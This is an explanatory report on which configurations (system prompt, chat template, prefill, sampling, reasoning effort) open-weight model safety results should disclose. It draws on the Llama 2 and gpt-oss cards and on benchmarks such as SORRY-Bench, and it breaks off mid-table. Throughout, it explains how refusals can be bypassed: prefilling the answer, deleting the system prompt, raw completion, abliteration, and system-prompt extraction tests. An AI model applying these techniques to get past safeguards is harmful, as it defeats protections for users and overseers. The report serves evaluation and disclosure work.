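# Which configurations safety results for open-weight language models should report

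## What is a configuration, and who controls it once weights are published?

An open-weight language model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they hold what the model has learned. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude models have closed weights: customers send requests to machines that Anthropic or one of its partners runs, and never handle the weights themselves. (Open weights are also a different thing from open source, which in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* means that the source code is public. Kimi is both.)

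Most developers train their chat models to refuse some requests, and many publish figures on how reliably the models refuse. Testers send the model a set of harmful requests, a grader (often another model) judges whether each answer is harmful, and the developer reports the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of requests that the model answered harmfully. When the testers try to defeat the refusals, this share is called the attack success rate.

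Such a rate depends on both the weights and the configuration, which is everything around the weights that shapes an answer, from the text placed before the conversation to the filters on the model's input and output. Let $R(w, c)$ be the harmful compliance rate of weights $w$ under configuration $c$, with the requests and the grader held fixed. A developer who publishes one rate has reported $R$ at a single value of $c$, but whoever runs an open-weight model chooses $c$.

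### How a chat model receives its input

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for people who run open models, explains that all language models, chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens. Tokens are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. Rules, questions and answers all share this one sequence. A developer first trains the model on a huge body of text, which yields a base model that will continue any text. Further training on conversations yields an instruction-tuned model, which follows instructions and usually refuses some of them. This second round of training changes which continuations are likely, but the model still works by continuing a sequence.

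A chat template turns a conversation into the single string the model needs. It takes a list of messages, each with a role ("system" for the rules, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model), and joins them in order, with special tokens that mark who is speaking. It usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model continues with an answer. Without that marker, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Markers can differ even between models built on the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts tags around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B labels every speaker, and either model would perform drastically worse with the other's markers.

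The finished string does not record who wrote each part. A system message produces the same tokens whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, and an assistant turn produces the same tokens whether the model generated it or a user typed it.

### One request, four conditions

Suppose the developer recommends the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Answer briefly." and a user makes a harmless request, "How long should I boil an egg?" The same weights can receive the request in at least four ways.

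| Condition | What the model receives, in order | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended system prompt | System marker and the recommended text; user marker and the question; assistant marker | A whole answer, probably a short one |
| No system prompt | User marker and the question; assistant marker | A whole answer, with no rule about length |
| Prefilled answer | Everything in the recommended condition, then the words "For a soft yolk," with no end marker | The rest of a sentence that the user began |
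| Raw completion | The question alone, with no markers | Any text that plausibly follows: perhaps an answer, perhaps a second question about eggs |

The difference matters little in the egg example. It matters more for a request the model has learned to refuse, because a refusal is also a continuation, and it normally begins with the first words of the assistant's turn. With a prefilled answer, the user has already written the start of that turn, and in raw completion the markers that surrounded the model's training conversations are missing.

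Prefilling is an ordinary feature. Hugging Face recommends it for getting answers in a fixed format, and its text-generation tool by default treats any conversation that ends with an assistant message as a prefill. With reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, a user can prefill either the answer, which closes the reasoning block before the model has written anything in it, or the reasoning, which leaves the block open. If a report mentions only "prefill", readers can't tell which of these the testers did.

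"No system prompt" is also ambiguous. According to OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss format, what most people would call the system prompt goes in a "developer" message, while the system message holds the model's identity, the date and the reasoning effort. A tester who removed "the system prompt" could have removed either one. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly outside this format, so a low harmful compliance rate in raw completion might reflect garbled output rather than refusals.

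### Who controls each setting

Other settings leave the conversation alone and change how the model runs. At every step the model gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. When it is near zero, the highest-scoring token is almost always chosen, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Two other settings limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Unless the settings remove the randomness, a model can refuse a request on one draw and comply on the next, so a single response doesn't show how often it refuses.

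Reasoning effort governs how much a reasoning model writes before it answers. A gpt-oss user sets it with a line of text in the system message, and it can have a large effect on capability. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the larger model scores 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high, without tools, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Numerical precision is the number of bits that store each weight. Fewer bits save memory but introduce some rounding. Finally, external safeguards are the filters and monitors that run outside the weights. Developers can release these with a model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial for a user to disable.

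Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the source of the examples in the middle column, show how much of the configuration a host can set for its customers.

| Setting | Behind a hosted service | After download |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The customer writes it, within limits that the host sets | The user writes, edits or deletes it |
| Chat template | The host | The user, who can edit it or assemble the tokens by hand |
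| Prefill | The host allows or blocks it; Claude Fable 5 requests with a prefill return an error | The user |
| Raw completion | The host decides whether to offer it | The user |
| Temperature and sampling | The host sets the range; Claude Sonnet 5 requests with non-default values return an error | The user |
| Reasoning effort | The customer picks from the host's levels; on Claude Fable 5 nobody outside Anthropic can switch reasoning off | The user, sometimes by editing one line |
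| Numerical precision | The host | The user, when choosing a file or loading the model |
| External safeguards | The host; Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5 requests and on answers as they form | The user installs them, or does not |

A host can also withdraw a configuration it has offered. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once promoted prefilling as a powerful technique, but Anthropic removed the option for every customer of Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. Anthropic lists the change without giving a reason, so there is little basis for calling it a safety measure. OpenAI cannot withdraw an option this way for gpt-oss. It plainly expects people to change the format themselves, since its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* includes directions for readers who write their own chat templates.

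Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs the model and sells access. They are much like customers of any hosted model, except that the host is not the developer and has to implement the format itself. Mistakes are enough of a risk that OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* is written partly for developers who want to check a provider's work. A customer of a careless provider could be using an unusual configuration without knowing it.

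The default configuration is the group of settings that apply when a user follows the developer's published instructions and changes nothing. When the instructions omit a setting, the default can vary. For example, if the developer recommends a system prompt but no temperature, the temperature depends on the software, so two people who both changed nothing may run different configurations. An adversarial configuration is one that someone chose to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, without changing the weights. A lot of real use is neither default nor adversarial, such as when a company replaces the recommended system prompt with its own persona for no hostile purpose.

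### Changing the weights instead

Some methods change the model itself. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to remove refusals or increase harmful capability. "Abliteration" removes a model's tendency to refuse. CBS News found more than 8,000 models by searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

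Tests of configurations and tests of fine-tuning measure different things, because changing a configuration draws on what the weights already hold and whatever the user pastes into the prompt, while fine-tuning can add to what the weights hold. When OpenAI simulated an attacker on gpt-oss, it rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It also trained one version on expert biology data and another on cybersecurity exercises, and evaluated these versions separately from the default model. Fine-tuning can also require more resources. Anyone can delete a system prompt, whereas OpenAI assumed its attacker had strong training infrastructure and a large computing budget.

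Configuration matters for people who change settings for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a model on a smaller graphics card or following a different house style. They keep the original weights and may well assume that the published safety result still applies. Tests of configurations, such as measuring a model without its system prompt, can establish less about determined wrongdoers, because they can download an unrestricted model that somebody else has already altered.

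(Precision sits awkwardly between the two categories, since rounding does alter the stored numbers. But it needs no training, and people do it to save memory, so it belongs more naturally with configuration.)

### Model cards and the choice of what to report

Developers usually publish their test results in a model card, a document that describes a model's uses, tests and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, proposing a record of one or two pages for every released model. It pointed to the electronics industry, whose datasheets give a component's performance under different test conditions, and observed that machine learning had no standard stress tests. The practice spread widely enough for *What's documented in AI?* (2024) to analyse some 32,000 cards. It found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a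 model.

One of the nine sections in the original proposal covers "factors", the conditions under which performance may vary. These include groups of people, instruments and environments, such as the camera settings and lighting for a face detector. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to list the foreseeable factors and the factors they tested, and to explain any gap between the lists. In their own example, the card for a smile detector lists camera type, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but gives results only for age and gender because the public dataset had no labels for the rest. System prompts and chat templates also fit this scheme because they are foreseeable conditions that change the result.

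The paper contains a small precedent for reporting across settings. A classifier reports a smile when its score passes a threshold that the user can move, so Mitchell and colleagues suggested that digital cards include a slider for viewing performance at other thresholds. But they doubted that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, and they listed "adversarial testing" among the tools that might accompany the card, so a developer who prefers to keep adversarial results out of the card can cite the same paper. The argument from factors looks stronger for open weights, since every downloader can change these settings, whatever the motive. OpenAI comes close to conceding this by calling the gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card, on the grounds that other people would build the systems around the model and make their own decisions about safety.

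An application builder needs separate safety results for the default configuration and for each adversarial one, because a single worst-case figure would mix risks she faces with risks she doesn't. If she follows the developer's instructions, the default result is the closest match to her product. But she will probably replace the recommended system prompt with her own, and the default result doesn't show how much the model's refusals depended on that prompt. A test without the system prompt would show this. A test with prefilled answers is relevant to her only if her users can write into the assistant's turn.

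A regulator has to consider everyone who will run the model, including careless and malicious users. The default result covers the people who follow instructions. Adversarial results show how far the rate of compliance with harmful requests can rise without further training. Even with both results, the regulator cannot work out how often the model complies with harmful requests in actual use. That would require knowing the share of such requests made under each configuration, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models.

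The main difficulty for a developer deciding whether to release a model is that nobody can recall the weights afterward. After outside evaluators found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A result from the default configuration still helps the developer compare versions or check that the refusal training worked. But it is weak evidence for the release decision, because it depends on strangers leaving the settings alone. Testing adversarial configurations removes that dependence, but the developer still needs a separate test of what fine-tuning can do.

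## What do open-weight model cards say about the settings they tested?

Meta and OpenAI both described some of the settings they used to test the capabilities of their open-weight models, but left out most of the settings for their safety tests. To use a published safety result properly, developers, application builders and regulators need to know which configuration produced it and whether the testers also tried one meant to make the model comply.

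### Llama 2-Chat

Meta's Llama 2-Chat is an early example of an open-weight model with a detailed account of its safety testing from its developer. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts (1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations). Three human raters scored each response from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and a response counted as a violation if the majority gave it a 1 or a 2. The resulting "violation percentage" is a harmful compliance rate.

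The rate for the 34-billion-parameter version was 4.45%. Meta was delaying that version's release because it had not had time to test it sufficiently. Falcon, a competing open model, had a similar rate of 3.88%, but it usually replied in a sentence or two, which left less room for unsafe content and also made it less helpful. Across all the models, longer conversations tended to draw more unsafe responses than single messages.

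The system prompt is harder to determine. An appendix lists the system prompts for a different human evaluation, which used more than 4,000 ordinary requests such as factual questions and writing tasks. There, Meta instructed Llama 2-Chat to be helpful "while being safe" and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Meta gave the same prompt to ChatGPT, PaLM and Falcon, which had no system prompt of their own. Two other open models, MPT and Vicuna, kept their own prompts, which contain instructions to be helpful but nothing about safety.

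The section on the safety evaluation doesn't mention a system prompt, so readers can't tell from it whether Meta used the same system prompts there. If it did, MPT and Vicuna were tested without the safety instruction that Llama 2-Chat, ChatGPT and Falcon received. That could have affected the ranking, in which MPT and Vicuna had higher violation percentages than the other three. They may well have been less safe anyway, but Touvron and colleagues had reason to think the instruction mattered, since they found elsewhere in the paper that a safety prompt raised their model's safety scores.

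Sampling settings follow the same pattern. For code generation tests, the paper gives a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how many attempts the model had, but the section on safety gives neither. Meta did attach caveats to its safety results about the limits of the prompt set, the subjectivity of the raters and the guidelines, and content standards that probably favoured its own model, but none of these concerns the configuration.

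Meta also recruited more than 350 people to attack the model, a practice called red teaming. It measured progress by the average number of violation-triggering prompts each person found per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the 7-billion-parameter model. The red teamers used hypothetical questions, misspellings, long dialogues and languages other than English, all of which change the request but not the configuration. Meta was therefore searching for harder requests, presumably at a single $c$, whereas $R(w, c)$ keeps the requests fixed and lets $c$ vary.

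### The default results for gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 card for gpt-oss contains much more about settings, though mainly for capability tests. OpenAI ran the main capability benchmarks in high reasoning mode with "the model's default system prompt" and published a table of results at low, medium and high effort for both model sizes. These details give anyone who wants to repeat the tests a reasonable start.

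The safety chapter of OpenAI's model card is titled "Default Safety Performance", and OpenAI notes that results describe default performance unless it says otherwise. The tables on disallowed content, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions don't give the system prompt or the reasoning level. OpenAI probably used the same default system prompt as before. The reasoning level is harder to infer, because OpenAI describes three levels in the card without naming a default. The level is set by a line in the system message, so a reader who doesn't know the exact system message doesn't know the level either.

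HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, is a partial exception. OpenAI describes it as a measure of both performance and safety, and gives scores at all three reasoning levels. On the part that several physicians had validated, gpt-oss-120b scored 90.6% at low effort, 90.8% at medium and 89.9% at high. Three columns were enough to show that reasoning effort made little difference here, though refusals may not be as stable.

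OpenAI scored its disallowed content tests with a metric called "not_unsafe", the share of outputs that a grader model did not judge to violate the relevant policy. Subtracting it from 1 gives roughly the harmful compliance rate. On the older of two request sets, gpt-oss-120b scored at least 0.967 in every category, and OpenAI acknowledges that its recent models have saturated this set. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, has longer conversations that are closer to real use. There gpt-oss-120b scored from 0.967 for sexual content involving minors down to 0.692 for non-violent illicit requests.

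That last figure means that about 31% of the outputs were unsafe. On the older set, the category with nearly the same name scored 1.000, which means none were unsafe. The weights were identical and the configuration presumably was too, so the difference comes from the requests. Two developers who report "harmful compliance under default settings" could easily differ by thirty points just because they used different requests. Anyone measuring the effect of a configuration has to test each configuration on the same requests.

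OpenAI compared these results with those of o4-mini, one of its closed reasoning models, and found that gpt-oss tended to do significantly better on the newer set. It noted that the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse than o4-mini on violent illicit requests (0.744 against 0.845). The larger model also did worse there, at 0.817, but OpenAI didn't mention this in its summary.

Several smaller details would matter to someone trying to reproduce the tables:

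- OpenAI gives no temperature and no number of conversations or repeated draws per category. For its hacking challenges, by contrast, it made 16 attempts at each one and reported a score based on 12 attempts.
- In a long conversation, OpenAI tells developers to remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns. The newer request set consists largely of long conversations, so a host that leaves the old reasoning in would be running something other than the recommended configuration.
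- OpenAI did not train the model to keep its reasoning within the safety policies, and it warns that the reasoning can contain language that breaks them. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read this text. OpenAI says that its graders checked "completions", which leaves it unclear whether they read the reasoning or only the final answer.

Numerical precision has the clearest default of any setting. OpenAI did the later stages of training with most of the weights rounded to 4.25 bits each, so the compact version people download is the version OpenAI trained, and any further rounding departs from the default.

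### Jailbreaks and conflicting instructions

The same chapter has a table of results for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Using a method called StrongReject, OpenAI took requests from its refusal tests, inserted a known jailbreak into each, and scored the responses with the same graders. The larger model scored between 0.979 and 0.993 across four categories and the smaller one between 0.960 and 0.982, about the same as o4-mini.

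The results look better with jailbreaks than without them. With a jailbreak, gpt-oss-120b produced unsafe output about 2% of the time on prompts about non-violent crime, compared with 31% on non-violent illicit requests without a jailbreak in the newer set. This is most likely because OpenAI put the jailbreaks into the older, easier requests, though it describes their source only as the safety refusal evaluation earlier in the card. Even if that inference is wrong, the jailbreak table is a poor guide to the worst case, because OpenAI doesn't list which jailbreaks it used, and "known" ones are the easiest for a developer to train against.

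Other tests cover the "instruction hierarchy", OpenAI's term for ranking instructions by their source. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to put the system message first, then the developer message, then the user. In one test, a user tries to extract the exact text of the system prompt. The larger gpt-oss model scored 0.832 for resisting this and the smaller one 0.881, compared with 0.993 for o4-mini. In another, the user tries to make the model say "access granted" when the system message forbids it unless a secret condition is met. The larger model scored 0.780, the smaller one 0.639, and o4-mini 0.917.

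The remaining tests ask the model to protect a phrase or a password. When the instruction was in the system message, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.912 for protecting the phrase and 0.965 for the password, both slightly behind o4-mini. The smaller model did worse when the instruction was in the developer message, scoring 0.661 for protecting a phrase against o4-mini's 0.912. The larger model outperformed o4-mini in one case, with a perfect score for protecting passwords when the instruction was in the developer message.

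OpenAI acknowledges that both gpt-oss models are relatively robust to known jailbreaks but weaker than o4-mini at stopping users from overriding the system message, so a company that builds on gpt-oss may get less protection from a carefully written system prompt than OpenAI gets from one on o4-mini. It adds that companies can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. This is useful to developers whose customers can type only in the user's turn.

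The tests in the gpt-oss model card are much less informative about people who run the weights themselves. OpenAI introduces the tests with the concern that, if a host lets its customers write developer messages, they might use them to get around the model's guardrails. But in every test that OpenAI describes, the system or developer message contains a legitimate rule and the user tries to break it, so no test covers a harmful instruction in the developer message. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can also write the system message, which is at the top of the hierarchy. Training a model to obey that message more reliably helps against hostile users, but it could plausibly make things worse when the person writing the message is hostile.

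The card also reports no tests in which the tester writes the opening of the model's answer, removes the system message or drops the chat template. OpenAI may have run such tests internally.

### Tests of gpt-oss after adversarial fine-tuning

OpenAI went further in testing changes to the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The version trained for biology had a web browser, and the one trained for cybersecurity was trained on puzzles that involve breaking into a system to find a hidden string. The safety tables don't give a reasoning level, but according to the model card, OpenAI used the highest setting throughout this training and evaluation.

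OpenAI mainly tested whether either version reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for tracking severe risks, and its internal safety group concluded that neither did. The biology version was strong on written questions. All the models compared beat the 80th-percentile score of PhD-level experts (63%) on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. But all fell short of the corresponding expert score (36.4%) on a harder test that required finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. On one set of hacking puzzles, the cybersecurity version came within three percentage points of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks, even with hints.

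OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology, and it described the test conditions in enough detail for a reader to check its reasoning, which scores alone would not allow. In one comparison, gpt-oss had a browser and, in some versions, adversarial fine-tuning. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 had neither, and OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals. These conditions favoured gpt-oss. The other models would probably have done better with the same help, so OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was already available is, if anything, cautious.

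The conclusion depends on when the models were compared. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 came out partway through. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss independently, found it generally better than an unmodified R1. Other open models matched it only once Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 were released.

Outside reviewers also influenced the method. SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI systems, made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One of these led it to report refusals separately from other failures. A model that refuses to answer gets the same low score as one that doesn't know the answer, but once someone can remove the refusals, a low score is reassuring only if it reflects a lack of knowledge.

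For biology and cybersecurity, these tests may reduce the need to test other configurations. If a well-resourced team can't bring the model to High capability by training it to comply and then teaching it the subject, deleting the system prompt is unlikely to do so. OpenAI does warn that its hacking results are probably lower bounds, since better tools around the model could raise them. But the default tables also cover harassment, extremism, self-harm and personal data, and for these OpenAI published no results from fine-tuned weights or a changed configuration. The fine-tuned tests also measure capability, so they don't show how often the unmodified model complies under other settings.

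OpenAI writes in its model card that testing should ideally cover the different changes other people might make to a model once they have its weights. However, it reported results only for the default configuration and for expensive fine-tuning, leaving out the changes a user could make in an afternoon with a text editor.

### A model tested in a use OpenAI advised against

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (October 2025) comes closer to testing the middle of the range. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are versions of gpt-oss trained further to classify whether a piece of text violates a written policy that the operator supplies. They are not meant for chatting with the public, but the report includes the full set of chat safety tests on the grounds that "it is possible for someone to use the models in this way".

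OpenAI summarised the results as generally on par with gpt-oss, with minor degradations in some categories. But on the newer request set, both safeguard models scored below their gpt-oss counterparts in nine of the eleven categories. For the larger model, the rate of unsafe output rose from 5.0% to 13.6% on requests that express an intent to self-harm. For the smaller model, it rose from 25.6% to 34.3% on violent illicit requests. Some scores improved, including the smaller model's score on sexual content involving minors, where unsafe output fell from 13.4% to 3.3%.

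The jailbreak results were nearly unchanged for the larger model and between one and five points worse for the smaller one. Most of the instruction-hierarchy scores also fell. The smaller model's score for protecting a phrase named in the developer message fell from 0.661 to 0.439, although the larger model's score for keeping its system prompt secret rose from 0.832 to 0.993.

These differences come from the extra training, so they don't measure the effect of a configuration. The report is more interesting as a precedent, because OpenAI tested a use that it advises against and published numbers that were mostly somewhat worse than the originals. It tested that use because nobody can prevent it once the weights are public. The same reasoning would apply to running gpt-oss without its system message, which takes a downloader less effort than building a chatbot out of a classifier.

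OpenAI did not state the reasoning level for any of the safety tables, although it gave results at all three levels for a test of multilingual knowledge. It also did not repeat the adversarial fine-tuning, judging that the earlier findings still applied because the extra training had added no biological or cybersecurity data.

The table below sets the three accounts side by side. For Llama 2-Chat it covers the sections on red teaming and safety evaluation.

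| | Llama 2-Chat (2023) | gpt-oss (August 2025) | gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt in the safety tests | None named; an appendix lists prompts for a different evaluation | "Default performance" only; OpenAI names the default system prompt for capability benchmarks | None named |
| Chat template | None named | OpenAI describes its own format, without tying it to the safety tables | Same format, named as the one used in training |
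| Temperature and sampling | None given | None given | None given |
| Reasoning mode | Does not apply | None given for refusals or jailbreaks; highest for the fine-tuned versions | None given for safety; three levels for the multilingual test |
| External filters during the tests | None mentioned | None mentioned; OpenAI says some deployments will need extra safeguards | None mentioned |
| Adversarial requests | About 2,000 prompts, plus red teaming by over 350 people | Known jailbreaks; users trying to override rules | Same tests as gpt-oss |
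| Adversarial configuration | No results | No results | No results, though OpenAI tested a use it advises against |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | No results | Biology and cybersecurity | Findings carried over from gpt-oss |

### Surveys of other developers

Casper and colleagues looked more widely than these two companies at what developers report about safeguards specific to open weights. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they picked the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October and chose the most downloaded model from each. They read the technical reports and model cards and recorded how much space each one gave to five topics, on a scale from no mention to a dedicated section or paper.

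Among other topics, Casper and colleagues looked for any mention of testing under tampering, such as adversarial fine-tuning, for ten models. They found such a test only for gpt-oss, and no mention of one for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Z.AI's GLM-4.5 or the research model Llada-8B. By comparison, six of the ten had at least a sentence on removing harmful material from the training data.

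This is decent evidence that tests of modified weights were rare among popular models in 2025. It doesn't show whether the same developers tested jailbreaks or different system prompts, because Casper and colleagues deliberately left out tests that work equally well on closed models. A blank for Gemma 3 doesn't mean Google ran no adversarial prompts. Casper and colleagues also caution that "no mention" doesn't imply a developer did nothing, and that their table isn't a scorecard. The survey predates every model released in 2026.

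Open-weight model cards mention filters in passing. Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and NVIDIA (NemoGuard) have each released companion models that screen inputs or outputs. A developer with such a filter can report two default results, one with the filter running and one without. Someone who downloads only the main model needs the result without the filter.

Casper and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gaps in reporting: developers aren't using the techniques, they use them without saying so, or the techniques aren't yet good enough. The third is a fair excuse for gaps on tamper-resistant training, but a weak one for leaving out a system prompt or temperature, since the tester had to choose both to run the test.

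In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had some kind of model card. They searched the cards for keywords from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards agency, and counted 376 models, or 75.2%, as having safety-specific fields.

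The three-quarters figure is probably too high, because the keyword list includes ordinary words such as "capabilities", "availability", "environment" and "synthetic". A card that mentioned a model's coding capabilities would count under both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These are the two most common categories in the survey, with 288 and 256 models, ahead of harmful bias with 183. Three quarters is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of cards that discuss safety, and the share that discuss it in any depth must be lower.

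Chae and colleagues report that safety sections frequently rely on broad disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without describing how anyone tested it, what failures they saw or which adversarial conditions make safety worse. This is the finding most relevant to settings, but it is a qualitative judgement, and they don't say how many cards fit the description. The Meta and OpenAI documents, which are far more detailed than a typical card, are consistent with it. Some of the missing information may also be in longer technical reports rather than in the cards on Hugging Face.

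A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related keywords its card contained. The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more of these keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models fewer. Chae and colleagues conclude that documentation depends on each company's habits rather than on demand from users, which suggests that downloaders have so far put little effective pressure on developers to disclose more.

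As a remedy, they propose a standard "safety card" for open-weight models. It has fields for how the model responds to direct harmful requests, paraphrases, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, and for the test set size, grader type and date. It also covers the most effective way to bypass the model's safeguards and the effort this takes, which is more than OpenAI or Meta disclosed about the unmodified weights. But numerical benchmarks are optional, and the card has no field for the system prompt, chat template, sampling settings or reasoning mode behind a result, so a developer could complete it and readers still couldn't repeat the test.

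## How much does the recommended system prompt change the result?

Neither Meta nor OpenAI said which system prompt it used for its safety results, for Llama 2-Chat and gpt-oss respectively. The omission matters because a system prompt can greatly change how often some open-weight models comply with harmful requests. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat complied with 14% of unsafe requests with no system prompt and 2% with one that stressed safety.

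### Why the effect disappears with the prompt

If $s$ is the system prompt, $x$ the user's request and $y$ an answer, a model with weights $w$ draws its answer from

$$P(y \mid s, x; w)$$

A line about avoiding harm in the system prompt $s$ makes refusals more probable because instruction tuning trained the model to follow text in that position. The line doesn't change the weights $w$, so if a user deletes it, the model samples from $P(y \mid x; w)$ and the extra refusals disappear.

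A developer can train some of the system prompt's effect into the weights. Meta did this for Llama 2-Chat with a method called context distillation. It put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of adversarial requests, collected the safer answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the sentence, so that deleting the prompt would reduce safety less. Meta found that the method could also make answers vague and cause more false refusals on ordinary requests. It therefore used distillation only on adversarial requests, and only where its safety scoring model scored the new answer higher than the old one.

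### Rates with and without a safety prompt

SORRY-Bench is a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The paper that introduced it tested five Llama and Gemma models with no system prompt, with a prompt that stressed both safety and helpfulness, and with one that mentioned only helpfulness. The paper's own grader, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on human judgements, graded the answers.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, using the same grader and 403 of the same requests. The researchers wrote their own long safety prompt, with instructions for handling five sensitive subjects, including suicide and weapons, and used "You are a helpful assistant" as the generic alternative. The table gives the harmful compliance rate in each condition.

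| Model | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Helpfulness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 14% | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 12% | 4% | 7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 22% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 35% | 19% | 34% |
| Gemma Instruct 7B | 18% | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.1% | 13.6% | 13.2% |

The safety prompt lowered the rate for every model. Llama 2-Chat's rate fell a lot despite its context distillation, which had evidently not captured the prompt's whole effect. A developer who tested Llama 3 70B only with the safety prompt would have published a rate of 19%, although the rate without a prompt was 35%.

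The helpfulness prompt also lowered every rate, which is harder to interpret because it contained no safety instruction. Perhaps the models saw a system prompt in most of their training conversations and behave a little differently without one, though nobody tested that explanation here. Some of the smaller differences may also be noise. When SORRY-Bench reran six models with the randomness turned off, the rates moved by one to five points.

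For Qwen3.5-27B, the generic sentence did about as well as the long safety prompt on plain requests. The safety prompt's advantage appeared only when the researchers reworded the requests in 19 ways, such as slang, translation and persuasion. The average rate was then 25.4% with either no prompt or the generic sentence, and 19.0% with the safety prompt.

The grader could exaggerate these effects. It agreed well with human labels overall, but it sometimes mistook harmful answers that ended with a disclaimer for refusals. Safety prompts plausibly produce more disclaimers, in which case part of the measured improvement would come from added disclaimers rather than fewer harmful answers.

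Mistral recommended a short guardrail prompt with its first open-weight model. According to *Mistral 7B* (2023), the instruction-tuned version declined 100% of the harmful questions in the company's test when given this prompt. Mistral gave no matching figure for the model without the prompt, but SORRY-Bench results give a rough idea of what it might have been. In that benchmark, the first Mistral 7B Instruct complied with more than 90% of the requests when tested without a safety prompt.

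The two tests used different questions and graders, so subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake. SORRY-Bench also includes fairly mild categories, such as legal advice. But the same model complied with every request about harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes, the categories other models refused most often. The prompt probably accounted for much of Mistral's 100%.

The system prompt can account for most of the refusals when a rule goes beyond what the developer trained for. *MinorBench* (2025) tests requests that are unsuitable for children. Without a child-safety instruction, most of the six models tested refused fewer than 10% of them, and GPT-4o-mini refused 2% of those about physical danger. An explicit instruction greatly increased refusals for nearly every model, although reasoning models such as o3-mini still refused less consistently. An adult may have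 good reason to ask some of these questions, so a low rate without the prompt isn't necessarily a defect. But the builder of a homework app for children depends almost entirely on her own system prompt to get such requests refused.

Safety prompts can also backfire. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) tested several open models on requests that invited stereotypes about groups of people. Adding a safety prompt raised refusals most for Llama 2 but lowered them for Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5. Answers from Sailor and Falcon also became markedly more negative in sentiment and in how they portrayed the groups. The models were small and the requests were unusual, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a safety prompt helps until someone has measured its effect on that model.

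### The cost in harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero, so reports should also give the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. XSTest, a common test for this, has 250 harmless requests worded to look dangerous and 200 similar ones that are unsafe. *PsychoSafe* includes results for Qwen3.5-27B on both.

| System prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
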